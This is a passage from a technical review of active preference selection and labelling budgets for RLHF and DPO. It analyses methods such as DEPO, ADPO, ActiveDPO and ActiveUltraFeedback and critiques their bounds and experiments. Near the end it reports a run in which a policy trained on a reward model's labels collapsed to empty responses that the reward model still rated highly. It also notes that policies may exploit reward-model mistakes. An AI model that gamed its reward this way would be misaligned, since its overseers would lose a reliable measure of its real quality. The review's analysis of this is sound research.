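To prove the theorem, Chen and colleagues mainly assume, in addition to the Bradley–Terry model, that the win probability is a weighted sum of features of the two responses. With a linear reward, as in the small instance, the win probability follows an S-shaped curve instead. They extend the proof to more general models using a measure of complexity, but for a linear reward that measure may grow as the curve flattens. The theorem also requires the drift penalty to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

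### A bonus based on past comparisons

SE-POPO's bonus doesn't depend directly on which features the past comparisons have covered. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add this information in a method called DEPO. For each pair, they calculate

b = w √(zᵀV⁻¹z)

where V is the sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons plus a multiple of the identity matrix, and w sets the width of the interval. The bonus for a pair is the win probability that would result if the estimated reward gap were larger by b. The features come from a frozen copy of the starting model: the program averages the last internal layer over the words of a response and compresses the result to 512 numbers.

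This applies the logic of experimental design to policy training, but the theoretical gain is smaller than it seems. For a linear reward, the paper's general bound on regret grows with d√T. If the average of zzᵀ in every round is at least g times the identity matrix, so that the data cover every direction of the feature space, that term becomes √(dT/g), plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement for diverse data, but they also assume that z has length at most one, so g can't exceed 1/d and √(dT/g) can't be smaller than d√T. Apart from logarithmic factors, the new bound is therefore never better than the general one. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest allowed length of the weights, which is the problem SE-POPO addresses.

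The practical version of DEPO also differs from the theory. Zhang and colleagues set w so that a typical b stays near 0.02 however many labels the learner has, whereas a confidence interval would shrink as labels accumulate. They also calculate the bonus on past pairs, for which b is a fixed number, so b can change how strongly the bonus pushes the policy by a factor of at most eᵇ. That is a change of at most about 2 per cent for a typical pair, and about 22 per cent for a pair with ten times the typical b. Unless pairs with such a large b are common, b itself can explain little of any improvement.

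Another difference could explain more. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues simplify their bonus so that it lowers the probability of responses that the opponent wrote, whereas the formula in the DEPO paper raises it. The DEPO formula may contain a misprint, but if the program follows it as printed, the two methods push the policy in opposite directions.

### Tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with three other methods: DPO without a bonus, an optimistic method called XPO, and POPO, the procedure that SE-POPO repeats in each stage. They ran each method for three rounds, starting from the same version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and took all the labels from a reward model. The table shows the percentage of responses that beat those of a comparison model.

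| Method | Prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 |

In the first two columns, the reward model that supplied the labels also judged the responses, and all four methods are within two points of each other. The margins of error are around half a point, so DEPO's lead over POPO on the AlpacaEval prompts could be chance. The differences are larger in the last column, where a different model judged the responses. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same results for the first three methods. They warn that their policy's responses are about 4 per cent longer than DPO's, and suspect that the simplified bonus encourages this.

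DEPO also did better at programming, where the label depended on which of two programs passed more tests. On easy problems, 62.5 per cent of its first attempts were correct, compared with 58.4 per cent for the best alternative. On hard problems, the figures were 9.7 and 9.4 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly the feature differences cover the 512 directions, to show that the bonus leads to more varied comparisons. Their index of evenness, where 1 means perfectly even, is 0.81 for DEPO and 0.77 for POPO. But they also report that ten directions account for 59 per cent of DEPO's total spread, and by their formula the index can then be at most 0.06. The 0.81 and the 59 per cent can't both be right, so this part of the evidence doesn't support their explanation.

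The choice of opponent is easier to test on its own. Chen and colleagues trained with DPO, drawing either both responses from the current policy or one from it and one from the starting model. After two rounds, both versions beat the starting model in about 87 per cent of cases, but the average reward was higher when both responses came from the current policy (−3.35 compared with −4.09). After three rounds, that version also had the higher win rate (91.2 compared with 89.4 per cent). Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 0.8 points in the same direction with DEPO. A stronger opponent therefore seems to help, as the theory predicts, though by much less than the exponential factors would suggest. Neither group varied the reward range, so these experiments don't show whether the advantage grows with it.

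## Selecting comparisons for neural reward models and language models

The information matrix needs a fixed list of features for every response, but a neural reward model learns its features from the labels. One can still write its reward as

r(x, y) = θᵀφ_ω(x, y)

where φ_ω is the output of the last internal layer and ω stands for the weights in all the earlier layers. Training changes ω as well as θ, so the learner is uncertain about both. Since ω can contain billions of numbers, practical methods only approximate this uncertainty.

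### Four approximations

The simplest approximation treats ω as known. The learner runs each response through the current network, takes the last layer's output as φ, and computes z and M as before. With 4,096 features, M has about 17 million entries, which is easy to handle.

Another approximation uses g(x, y), the gradient of the reward with respect to all the network's weights. A small change Δ in the weights changes the reward by about gᵀΔ, so g replaces φ and the feature difference becomes z = g(x, y) − g(x, y′). For a linear reward, g equals φ. Gradients cover the earlier layers too, but the approximation holds only if training changes the weights so little that the gradients stay roughly the same. The learner also needs a backward pass for every response. With 7 billion weights, M would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the learner has to compress the gradients first.

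The learner can also measure uncertainty with an ensemble, which requires neither features nor a matrix. It trains several networks from different random starts and measures how much their predictions differ. The formula for expected information gain then averages over the networks instead of over plausible weights. This assumes that the predictions differ wherever the labels leave the reward uncertain, but networks with the same architecture and data can also make the same mistake. Each extra network adds training time, so ensembles are usually small. With five networks, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third, and a learner that picks the largest estimate among thousands of pairs will tend to pick overestimates.

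The last approach approximates the probability distribution over the network's weights. Dropout, for example, switches off random units in a single network and treats each resulting network as a plausible reward. Dropout is fast, but researchers dispute how well it represents uncertainty. The Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian centered on the fitted weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the information matrix, so it has the same problem with size as the gradient method.

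Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid the large matrix by letting the weights vary in only a few directions:

1. Train the network on a small starting dataset and store its weights at each step.
2. Find the directions in which the weights moved most.
3. Write all the weights as ω* + Au, where ω* is the trained network, the columns of A are these directions, and u is a short list of unknown numbers.
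4. After each label, update a Gaussian distribution over u with an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the S-shaped win probability with a straight line near the current estimate.
5. Draw many values of u, turn each into a full network, and choose the pair with the largest expected information gain.

The update uses only the newest label, whereas an ensemble usually retrains on all the labels. The method assumes that good rewards lie in the directions the network explored early in training. On simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik found that the method learned preferences at least as efficiently as four other approximations, including ensembles and dropout, and ran much faster. They did not test it on language models.

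### When the features move

The last-layer approximation can miss a difference between responses entirely. Take the small instance with accuracy weight 2 and brevity weight 0.5, and suppose that the network has a single internal feature:

φ = a × accuracy + b × brevity

Currently θ = 2, a = 1 and b = 0, although the correct value of b is 0.25. The two responses in the brevity comparison have the same φ, so z = 0. The last-layer method therefore treats this comparison as uninformative and uses all its labels on accuracy. Retraining on those labels doesn't correct b, because b has no effect on the predictions for pairs that are equally brief. In the gradient method, the brevity comparison has a gradient difference of (0, 0, 2) with respect to (θ, a, b), so a label there would provide information about b.

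Real networks have many features and rarely ignore a difference completely, but retraining can also make the learner's records out of date. Suppose the network has two features, accuracy and brevity, and the learner has bought 90 accuracy labels and 10 brevity labels. M then has 9.4 and 2.4 on its diagonal. If retraining swaps the positions of the two features, the old matrix gives the brevity comparison a standard error of 0.33 instead of the correct 0.65. The learner can fix this by recomputing z for all labelled pairs with the new network, but it still can't predict how the next round of training will change the features. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

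### Eight ways to choose pairs

The last-layer method can nevertheless work well if the features are good to begin with. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, whose preprint was called *Reviving The Classics*, compared random selection with seven scoring rules:

- D-optimal design on the last layer, using only the new batch
- the same design with the information from earlier labels added
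- a D-optimal design that ignores the label variances
- entropy, which picks the pairs with win probabilities closest to ½
- maximum difference, which picks the largest estimated reward gaps
- a coreset, meaning a small set of pairs that should give nearly the same fitted model as the whole pool
- BatchBALD, which estimates the expected information gain of a whole batch

They tested these on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The language model supplied fixed embeddings, lists of numbers representing each prompt and response, and a small network with three hidden layers learned the reward from them. In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and requested between 125 and 1,000 labels from an existing reward model. They then retrained the small network on all the labels collected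 so far, which takes only a few minutes even with 10,000 labels.

Shen and colleagues measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was. Both versions of D-optimal design that include the label variances beat the other methods on both datasets and with all three language models, and their results varied less between runs. The paper reports the gains as learning curves, not as a percentage of labels saved. Smaller batches helped the D-optimal methods, as expected if frequent updates keep the features and win probabilities current. The other methods showed no clear trend with batch size.

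To choose a batch quickly, they score each pair by how much slightly reducing its weight would lower the determinant of M for the entire pool, then take the highest-scoring pairs. This can go wrong in a small batch. Suppose the pool contains ten copies of the accuracy comparison and two of the brevity comparison. Each brevity pair scores 0.5 and each accuracy pair 0.1, so a batch of two contains only brevity pairs. The determinant of M for that batch is zero, the worst possible value. Adding pairs one at a time and updating M after each would avoid this. With hundreds of labels per batch the problem is probably smaller, and the experiments suggest the shortcut works well enough.

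Every method learned faster when the learner could also compare responses to different prompts. These comparisons show whether one prompt's responses are better overall than another's, which comparisons within a prompt cannot show. However, a person may not know what it means for one answer to be better than another when the questions are unrelated, as with a recipe and a proof, even though a reward model can easily score both.

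### D-optimal design for a policy

A developer who uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model whose uncertainty could guide the choice of pairs, only the reward that the policy implies, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive an information matrix for the policy itself. They assume that the policy is log-linear:

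π(y | x) is proportional to exp(ψᵀφ(x, y))

where ψ are the policy's weights. The constant of proportionality cancels when one divides the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt. DPO's win probability therefore becomes

p = σ(β(zᵀψ − b)), where b = log[π₀(y)/π₀(y′)]

The offset b comes from the starting model and is known. For a label ℓ, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ψ is β(ℓ − p)z. Differentiating once more and changing the sign gives the information in one label, and adding up the labels gives

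M = β² Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ

This is the information matrix for an ordinary reward, multiplied by β². That factor is the same for every pair, so it does not change which design is D-optimal for a given set of win probabilities. But p now comes from the policy. If the policy still equals the starting model, p is ½ for every pair, and the learner can choose pairs only by their feature differences.

ADPO repeatedly labels the pair with the largest value of p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is M plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. To save time in the experiments, ADPO re-estimates the policy only when the number of labels reaches a power of two, and it considers only 256 random candidates for each choice. A variant, ADPO+, estimates the win probabilities from labels on the entire pool and then picks a subset for training, so it can save computing time but not labels.

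For both versions, the largest error in any pair's log-odds is at most of order d/√n after n labels, up to logarithmic factors. With 4,096 features and 4,096 labels, d/√n is 64, although the paper's assumptions already limit the error in zᵀψ to 2. The log-linear assumption is also a poor fit for language models. A language model picks one word at a time, and the constant of proportionality for each word's probabilities depends on the words before it, so these constants don't cancel between two different responses.

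The method works well when the assumption holds. Kveton and colleagues built 65,536 artificial comparisons from image data with 384 features. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to get its maximum log-odds error as low as random selection did with 32,768. ADPO, which has to collect its labels, came second on this measure.

The results on language models are weaker. With Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 on 5,000 pairs from the Nectar dataset, ADPO+ gave the best likelihood and the widest margins between preferred and rejected responses. ADPO was among the best three of five methods at larger sample sizes, and no method clearly won on accuracy. Kveton and colleagues suggest that many of the responses are too similar in quality to separate reliably. The pool was also small. At 4,096 labels, any two methods must share at least 3,192 pairs, so the choice of method can't make much difference.

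### ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, replace the last-layer features with gradients. Only π depends on the weights being trained, so the gradient of the implied reward is β times the gradient of log π(y). The learner labels the pair with the largest value of

zᵀV⁻¹z, where z = g(x, y) − g(x, y′)

Here V is the sum of zzᵀ over all labelled pairs. The formula leaves out the label variances, so it favours pairs whose gradients differ from those already covered, even if the answer is predictable. The learner updates V after adding each pair to a batch, which discourages duplicates. It also recomputes the gradients of earlier pairs as the language model changes.

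The justification is that the error in the estimated reward gap is bounded by a term proportional to √(zᵀV⁻¹z) plus a small term. Lin and colleagues prove this bound for fully connected networks with extremely wide layers. The gradients of such networks barely change during training, so V stays accurate. They acknowledge that part of the argument is unproven for transformers, the architecture that language models use.

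The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to make the calculation manageable, training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. This cuts the number of entries in the gradient to 1 or 2 per cent of the full number, and a random projection then compresses it to 8,192 entries. Keeping more entries gave no further improvement. The gradients are also scaled to length one, which helped on question answering but made little difference on summaries. The paper justifies this scaling inconsistently, claiming in one passage that long texts have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones.

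In each round, the current language model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the learner chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B, on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. ActiveDPO's responses usually received higher rewards than those from random selection and two other active methods, though all the methods ended with similar rewards for Llama 2 on summaries. The comparison with APO, one of the two other active methods, is not quite fair because APO kept using the original responses while ActiveDPO got new ones each round.

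The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final responses. It was trained on real human preferences, but its scores can't show whether the policy had merely learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### When random selection wins

The other active method in these tests, from Muldrew and colleagues (2024), favours pairs with a large gap in implied reward. For Llama 2, it did worse than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule more extensively. At each training step, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy assigns its own responses the lowest probability on average, and then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

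They tried 27 combinations of task, language model and judge, with three runs for each. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of the 27. It won all six combinations in which a model from the GPT-5 family was the judge:

| Task and policy | Judge | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
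| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

In the last three rows, active selection produced a policy about as good as the starting model, so the labels had achieved almost nothing.

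Oh and colleagues see one possible advantage of active selection in some harmlessness tests, where it avoided the severe loss of general ability that random selection caused. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than nine points in six cases with random selection and in three with active selection. The large spread between runs suggests that often only one of the three runs collapsed. Active selection also led to collapses on the instruction data, so its advantage may be partly luck.

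Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. This difference matters when a reward model labels pairs almost instantly. If people did the labelling, the extra three minutes would be a small part of the total time.

### Large gaps can help

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also looked for large reward gaps, but with much better results. They collected responses from 30 language models of different sizes to about 60,000 prompts and had one pair per prompt labelled. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model estimated each response's reward and its standard deviation. Another language model supplied the labels by scoring both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.

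They compared nine selection methods, including:

- InfoMax, which picks the pair with the widest interval for the win probability
- double Thompson sampling (DTS), which draws two sets of rewards from the ensemble and takes the best response under each
- DRTS, their own method, which takes the best response under one draw and the worst under another
- DeltaUCB, also their own, which picks the pair with the highest optimistic win probability
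- DeltaQwen, which always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's is better, so it needs no labels

They used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvements over the untrained versions, whose average scores were 0.506 and 0.290.

| Method | Policy, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
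|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for the policy or 0.02 for the reward model. By this standard, InfoMax and DTS trained worse policies than random selection. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels were enough to beat random selection with 60,000. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also did better on the other three.

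InfoMax may do badly partly because it calculates an uncertainty interval for each response's reward separately, although comparisons only determine the differences between rewards. Suppose that one network in an ensemble gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 5 and 4. Both predict that the first response wins 73 per cent of the time. But each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2 across the networks, so with intervals of one standard deviation, InfoMax would put the win probability anywhere between 5 and 99 per cent. It could then choose this pair even though the networks agree completely about the comparison. Using the standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards would avoid this.

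Selecting pairs with large gaps worked for DRTS but failed in Oh and colleagues' experiments, probably because the two studies measure the gap differently. For a log-linear policy, the size of a DPO update on one pair is proportional to ℓ − p. If the policy already gives the winning response a 95 per cent chance, the update is only a tenth as large as for a pair at 50 per cent. Oh and colleagues' rule measures the gap with the policy itself, so it selects pairs that the policy already separates. DRTS measures the gap with a separate ensemble, and the policy starts at 50 per cent for every pair when DPO begins. The policy can therefore learn from a large difference in quality that it doesn't yet reflect. Responses from the 30 language models also differ more than one policy's responses to the same prompt.

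### What differs between the studies

| Study | Candidates | Batch | Source of labels | Active compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | about 20,000 pairs per round | 125–1,000 pairs | reward model | better with D-optimal design |
| Kveton and colleagues | 5,000 pairs | one pair at a time | existing dataset | no clear gain in accuracy |
| Lin and colleagues | 3,000 new pairs per round | 50 pairs | reward model | usually better with gradients |
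| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 responses per prompt | one pair per prompt | language model | better or worse, depending on the method |
| Oh and colleagues | new responses at each step | 64 prompts | reward models, GPT-5 | usually worse |

Batch size doesn't explain the disagreement, since Lin and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both used small batches. Both also used responses from the current policy, so such responses don't always make random selection good enough. The selection rule seems to matter more. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did worse than random selection in some of Lin and colleagues' tests, while the gradient method did better with the same language models and prompts. Oh and colleagues tested only Muldrew and colleagues' active rule, on policies with at most 7 billion parameters. Their results are good evidence against that rule but little evidence about D-optimal or gradient-based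 selection.

Two other studies found large savings in labels when the goal was an accurate reward model. In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), active selection matched the accuracy of ordinary data collection with 21 per cent of the labels. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that 256,000 actively selected items gave clearly better results than 256,000 random ones from a pool of over a million. That study trained a model to check individual steps of reasoning, so its labels were not comparisons between responses.

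None of the five studies in the table collected new labels from people. A reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response labels near-ties as consistently as easy comparisons, but people are less consistent on near-ties. A method that selects near-ties could therefore perform worse with human annotators than in these tests. The drop might be smaller for a method that selects clear differences.

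### Other models and better policies

Data selected for one language model may be less useful for another. Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma 2B on different halves of a dataset and then trained each copy on three separate sets of preferences. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest, which shows that the best data depend on what a model has already learned. However, because they formed the sets by grouping similar texts rather than by active selection, the experiment doesn't measure how much performance is lost when a model is trained on pairs selected for another.

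In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the ensemble that chose the pairs was separate from the policy and the reward model, yet training on those pairs improved both. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO as the training algorithm. DeltaQwen did much worse with those algorithms. Pairs with a clear difference in quality may therefore help many models, while pairs chosen to fill gaps in one model's knowledge could be less useful to others.

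Data that train an accurate reward model don't necessarily train a good policy. InfoMax's data produced a slightly better reward model than randomly selected data, but a worse policy. DeltaQwen's data produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Across all nine selection methods, the correlation between reward model improvement and policy improvement is about zero, although it rises to 0.78 without DeltaQwen. These results don't show whether a better reward model leads to a better policy, because DPO trains the policy without using the reward model.

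Zhou and Biyik trained policies on their learned rewards. Their method had a smaller advantage at this stage. Its policies were competitive with those from the other approximations, but not clearly better.

A policy can also score well on a reward model while producing useless responses. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a reward model called Beaver supplied the preference labels for training Gemma 2B. The average response to 16 test prompts shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps, and from step 500 onwards every response was empty. By then, Beaver rated the policy's responses above the starting model's more than 70 per cent of the time. Choosing comparisons that reproduce Beaver's preferences more accurately would not have prevented this, because Beaver preferred the empty responses.

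## Dividing a labelling budget among sources, annotators and question types

A reward model such as Beaver can label a comparison for almost nothing, while a doctor may need an hour to judge two answers about a treatment. The designs described so far budget by number of labels, as if every label cost the same. When costs differ, the learner has to divide a sum of money instead, and the best division also depends on how reliable the annotators are and what type of question they answer.

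### How prices change the design

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the price of one label on comparison i, and σ′ᵢ is its label variance. If the learner spends mᵢ on comparison i, it gets mᵢ/pᵢ labels, so the information matrix is

M = Σᵢ mᵢ (σ′ᵢ/pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

This is the earlier formula with money in place of labels and σ′ᵢ/pᵢ in place of σ′ᵢ. All the criteria still work. Quadrupling a label's price has the same effect on the division of money as cutting its variance to a quarter.

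Suppose that in the small instance, where accuracy has weight 2 and brevity has weight 0.5, an accuracy label costs 1 and a brevity label costs 4. The budget is 400.

| Aim | Rule for the number of labels | Labels, accuracy/brevity | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small uncertainty region | proportional to 1/p | 200/50 | 0.22, 0.29 |
| Small average variance | proportional to 1/√(σ′p) | 171/57 | 0.24, 0.27 |
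| No badly estimated gap | proportional to 1/σ′ | 144/64 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Every sign correct | proportional to 1/(s²σ′), where s = zᵀθ | 13.5/96.6 | 0.84, 0.21 |

D-optimality, which minimises the uncertainty region, spends 200 on each comparison. The determinant of M is proportional to the product of the two label counts, so raising either count by 1 per cent increases the determinant by the same amount. Each such rise costs 1 per cent of the money already spent on that comparison, so the two amounts must be equal at the optimum.

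When the goal is to minimise the average variance, spending one more unit of money on a comparison with n labels reduces the sum of the variances by about 1/(σ′pn²). Setting this reduction equal for both comparisons gives the square-root rule. A fourfold price difference therefore doubles the ratio of labels, from 1.5 to 1 under equal prices to 3 to 1.

The other two objectives depend on the worst comparison, so the learner has to bring both comparisons to the same level whatever their prices. The split of labels is therefore the same as with equal prices, 69/31 for the largest variance and 12/88 for the sign objective. Higher prices only reduce the total, which for the sign objective falls from 400 labels to 110. Since the learner can only buy whole labels, the best allocation for the sign objective is 16 and 96, which uses the budget exactly.

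These rules assume there is only one way to learn each weight. If the learner can choose between two comparisons that differ in the same direction, it should buy the one with the larger s²σ′/p. The brevity pair that is 4.8 units long gives 7.5 times as much information as the one-unit pair, so it is the better purchase at any price below 30.

A learner that picks one label at a time can choose the one with the highest expected information gain per unit of price. In the small instance, this leads to equal spending, as D-optimality requires. But it can be a poor choice near the end of the budget. With 10 left, the learner may prefer a label with a gain of 0.06 and a price of 1 to one with a gain of 0.5 and a price of 10. It then can't afford the expensive label, and ten cheap labels may bring less than 0.5 in total because their information overlaps.

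### Choosing the annotator together with the comparison

Annotators also differ in how reliable they are, and the same person may judge answers about music well and answers about law badly. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives each annotator a separate reliability for every category of prompt. An annotator with reliability q prefers the first response with probability σ(q zᵀθ). With q = 0 the answer is a coin toss, and with a large q the annotator almost always picks the response with the higher reward. One label then adds the information

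q²σ′(q zᵀθ) zzᵀ

At each step, the algorithm picks the conversation (a prompt with two responses) and annotator that together most increase the determinant of the information matrix.

The most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative one, as the paper proves. The small instance shows why:

| Reliability | Accuracy comparison: better response wins | Information | Brevity comparison: better response wins | Information |
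|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 62.2% | 0.235 |
| q = 3 | 99.8% | 0.022 | 81.8% | 1.342 |

On the brevity comparison, the careful annotator's label is almost six times as informative as the casual annotator's. On the accuracy comparison, it is only about a fifth as informative, because the careful annotator's answer is almost certain in advance. Reliability affects the log-odds in the same way as the length of z, so the ideal annotator again picks the better response about 92 per cent of the time.

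The paper's conclusion that developers should also ask people outside the law to judge answers to legal questions goes further than its theorem supports. In the model, everyone judges by the same reward weights, so a less reliable annotator adds noise but not a different point of view. The noise helps because the frequency of mistakes shows how large a reward gap is. If the learner only wants to know which response is better, the careful annotator is always the better choice. On the accuracy comparison, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a tie, which measures how quickly labels reveal the better response, is 0.68 for the careful annotator and 0.33 for the casual one.

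The algorithm treats all labels as equally expensive, but it could easily divide the information by the annotator's price. For a near-tie, the information is close to q²/4, so an annotator who is three times as reliable is worth up to nine times the price. On the brevity comparison, where the gap is larger, the same annotator is worth up to 5.7 times the price.

As the number of labels grows, choosing conversations and annotators jointly approaches the D-optimal design over all combinations of the two. Choosing only the conversations or only the annotators can at best match it. The paper chooses the final policy pessimistically, taking the one that does best under the least favourable weights in the confidence set. The policy's loss then shrinks like 1/√T with T labels.

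The paper tested the method in a simulation with five weights, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, and on PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models in which they scored the responses. On PRISM, each learned reward picked one response from the two to four available for a question, and the table shows the average score people gave the responses it picked.

| What the learner chooses | Average error in the weights, simulation | Average human score, PRISM |
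|---|---|---|
| Conversations and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 |
| Conversations only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 |

The joint choice performed best in both tests. In the simulation, most of the improvement came from choosing conversations. On PRISM, most of it came from choosing annotators, and choosing only conversations did worse than random selection. These PRISM results are for batches of 50. With batches of 100, the joint choice's lead over random selection fell from 1.0 to 0.5 points. The simulation errors are also large. The true weight vector has a length of 1.12, so estimating every weight as zero would have given a smaller error than the best method, although it would be useless for ranking.

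On PRISM, the learner first has to estimate how reliable the annotators are. The paper sorts annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, which gives 308 reliabilities, and estimates them together with the reward weights. The labels don't determine the overall scale of these estimates, so the paper sets it by convention. Fixing one reliability would be enough, but the paper sets the reliability of every group to 1 on the same topic, which also assumes that all 14 groups are equally reliable there. In a simulation, the method tolerated errors in the reliabilities it used for selection, but the paper tested only errors that made annotators look more reliable than they were.

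A deeper problem is that the model treats all disagreement as carelessness. Suppose one group prefers short answers and another prefers long ones just as strongly. If the fitted reward favours short answers, the second group's choices between answers of different lengths look like mistakes, and the model gives the group a low reliability. The learner may then stop asking this group for labels, even though its choices show that no single reward fits everyone.

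### Correct answers or preferences

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a budget between correct answers and preferences. For example, a moderator can investigate whether a post is dangerous, or just glance at two AI models' risk estimates and pick the more plausible one. In the paper's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), every item starts with two free AI guesses. A preference identifies the guess closer to the truth and costs 1. The correct answer has a higher price, P, and includes the preference, because the two guesses can be compared with it.

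The aim is to estimate a property of the whole population of items, such as the average risk. The estimator combines all three kinds of item. For a simple average, the standard efficient form adds up three terms for each item and averages the result:

1. f₀, a prediction from the item's features and the two AI guesses.
2. (f₁ − f₀)/a, if the learner bought at least a preference, where f₁ is the prediction that also uses the preference.
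3. (Y − f₁)/b, if the learner bought the correct answer Y.

Here a is the probability that the learner buys at least a preference for the item, and b is the probability that it buys the correct answer. If b is one in ten, each correct answer represents ten items, so the third term gets ten times the weight. The corrections keep the estimate accurate on average even if the predictions are poor.

This form leads to a simple rule for when preferences are worth buying. Let u be the share of the variance left after the AI guesses that a preference removes. If the probabilities are the same for every item, the variance that the learner can reduce is proportional to

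(1 − u)/b + u/a

and the expected spending per item is (P − 1)b + a. The minimum has a/b = √(u(P − 1)/(1 − u)). Buying some preferences alone makes sense only if a is larger than b, which requires

u > 1/P

If a correct answer is ten times as expensive, a preference must remove more than a tenth of the remaining variance.

The savings can be modest. With a budget of 1,000 and P = 10, the learner could buy 100 correct answers. If a preference removes 30 per cent of the variance, the best mix is about 91 correct answers and 88 preferences, which lowers the variance by 6.5 per cent compared with buying only correct answers. If a preference removes 60 per cent, the best mix is about 79 correct answers and 211 preferences, which lowers the variance by 29 per cent. A yes-or-no answer can't remove much more than 60 per cent when the remaining uncertainty follows a bell curve, because splitting the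 curve in the middle removes 64 per cent.

PCAL also lets the probabilities vary between items. It uses an initial set of items with correct answers to learn the probabilities that minimise the estimator's variance within the budget. It then uses these probabilities to choose at random what to buy for each item. Dong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no estimator does better in large samples. They also prove that PCAL does no worse than a natural baseline even if the predictions are badly fitted. The learner always needs some correct answers, because preferences between two guesses can't reveal an error that both guesses share.

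The real-data experiment estimated how hedging, such as "perhaps" or "I think", relates to the politeness of online requests. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.1 guessed the politeness scores, and human scores served as the correct answers. PCAL estimated the relationship more precisely than the baseline strategies for the same budget. However, Dong and colleagues computed the preferences by checking which model's guess was closer to the human score, rather than asking annotators, so every preference was error-free, as the theory assumes. Real annotators make mistakes when the two guesses are close, and a preference would then remove less variance.

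The method also needs something to count as the correct answer. Politeness scoring and medical diagnosis have this, but when people choose between two poems, there is no correct answer apart from the preference the learner is estimating.

### How many options to show

A question with more options gives more information if the person answers it, but more people may skip it. Fukuda and Inoue therefore choose the question with the largest value of

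chance of an answer × expected information gain

One method estimates the chance that people will answer a question, with a separate estimate for each number of options. If people have answered k out of n questions with a given number of options, the estimate is (a + k)/(a + b + n), where a and b describe the designer's initial guess. With a = b = 1 and eight answers to ten questions, the estimate is 75 per cent.

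The earlier formula for picking the best of K about equally good options makes a five-option question worth 1.6 two-option comparisons, so it is the better choice only if people answer it more than 62.5 per cent as often. The value stays below 2 for any K, so a question that people answer less than half as often as a two-option comparison is never the better choice.

The formula suits a survey in which each question uses up one contact with a respondent, whether or not they answer. If the developer pays only for answers, a skipped question wastes little, so the chance of an answer matters less. The developer should then divide the information gain by the price of an answer, which will be higher for long questions if they take more time. The formula also assumes that whether people answer depends only on the number of options. If people who like unusual products skip more questions than others,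 the estimated preferences will be biased no matter how many questions the developer asks.

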